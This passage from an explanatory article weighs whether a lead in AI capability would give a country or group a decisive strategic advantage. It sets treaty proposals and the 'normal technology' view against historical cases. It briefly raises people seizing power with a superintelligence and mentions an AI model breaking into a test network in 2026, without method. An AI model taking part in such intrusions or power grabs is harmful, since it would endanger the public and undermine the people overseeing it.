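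Hendrycks and colleagues object to proposals of this kind because they think countries will break any treaty without a threat of force behind it. Kokotajlo, who heads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, now favours an agreement. The nonprofit proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the plan Kokotajlo discussed with Lawfare, the United States and China would be extremely open about their AI research so that neither felt it had to race.

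### Capability and deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. On this view, power comes more from using a technology throughout an economy or an army than from having the best version first. Such widespread use takes years or decades, because organisations have to change how they work. A capability lead of a few months would then hardly matter, because others would have an equally good model before the leader could deploy its own widely.

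There is a good deal of evidence that the gains from a new technology depend on how well organisations adapt to it. Factory owners at first used electric motors simply to replace the central steam engine, and gained much more later, when they reorganised their factories. The American atomic force was unready in 1947. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. He told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI would depend mostly on how well armed forces absorbed it.

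A technology that is adopted slowly can still do harm. Pruet and colleagues point out that general-purpose technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For example, the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to find a ship's longitude, brought distant countries within reach of European navies. But such changes tend to favour the country that adopts the technology best, which may not be the one that had it first.

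The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some uses of AI need very little adoption. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* compares what different routes to dominance require. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, but cyberweapons need only a computer. The essay also raises the question of whether an employee who controlled a superintelligence for a few hours, or officers who held it for a few days during a coup, could gain a decisive advantage. Ultra, for example, worked without wide adoption because it depended on one codebreaking centre and the few commanders allowed to see the results. In 2026 an AI model broke into a hardened test network for about $50, with no military reorganisation needed.

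An attacker who can break into a network still needs much more to rule a country. Ultra was valuable because the Allies had ships, aircraft and armies to act on it. A country under cyberattack can also disconnect its systems, repair them and retaliate by other means. AI research is a more serious exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because only the laboratory that built the technology has to adopt it. But researchers there still need chips and time to run experiments, so an AI that thinks ten times as fast may not make progress ten times as fast.
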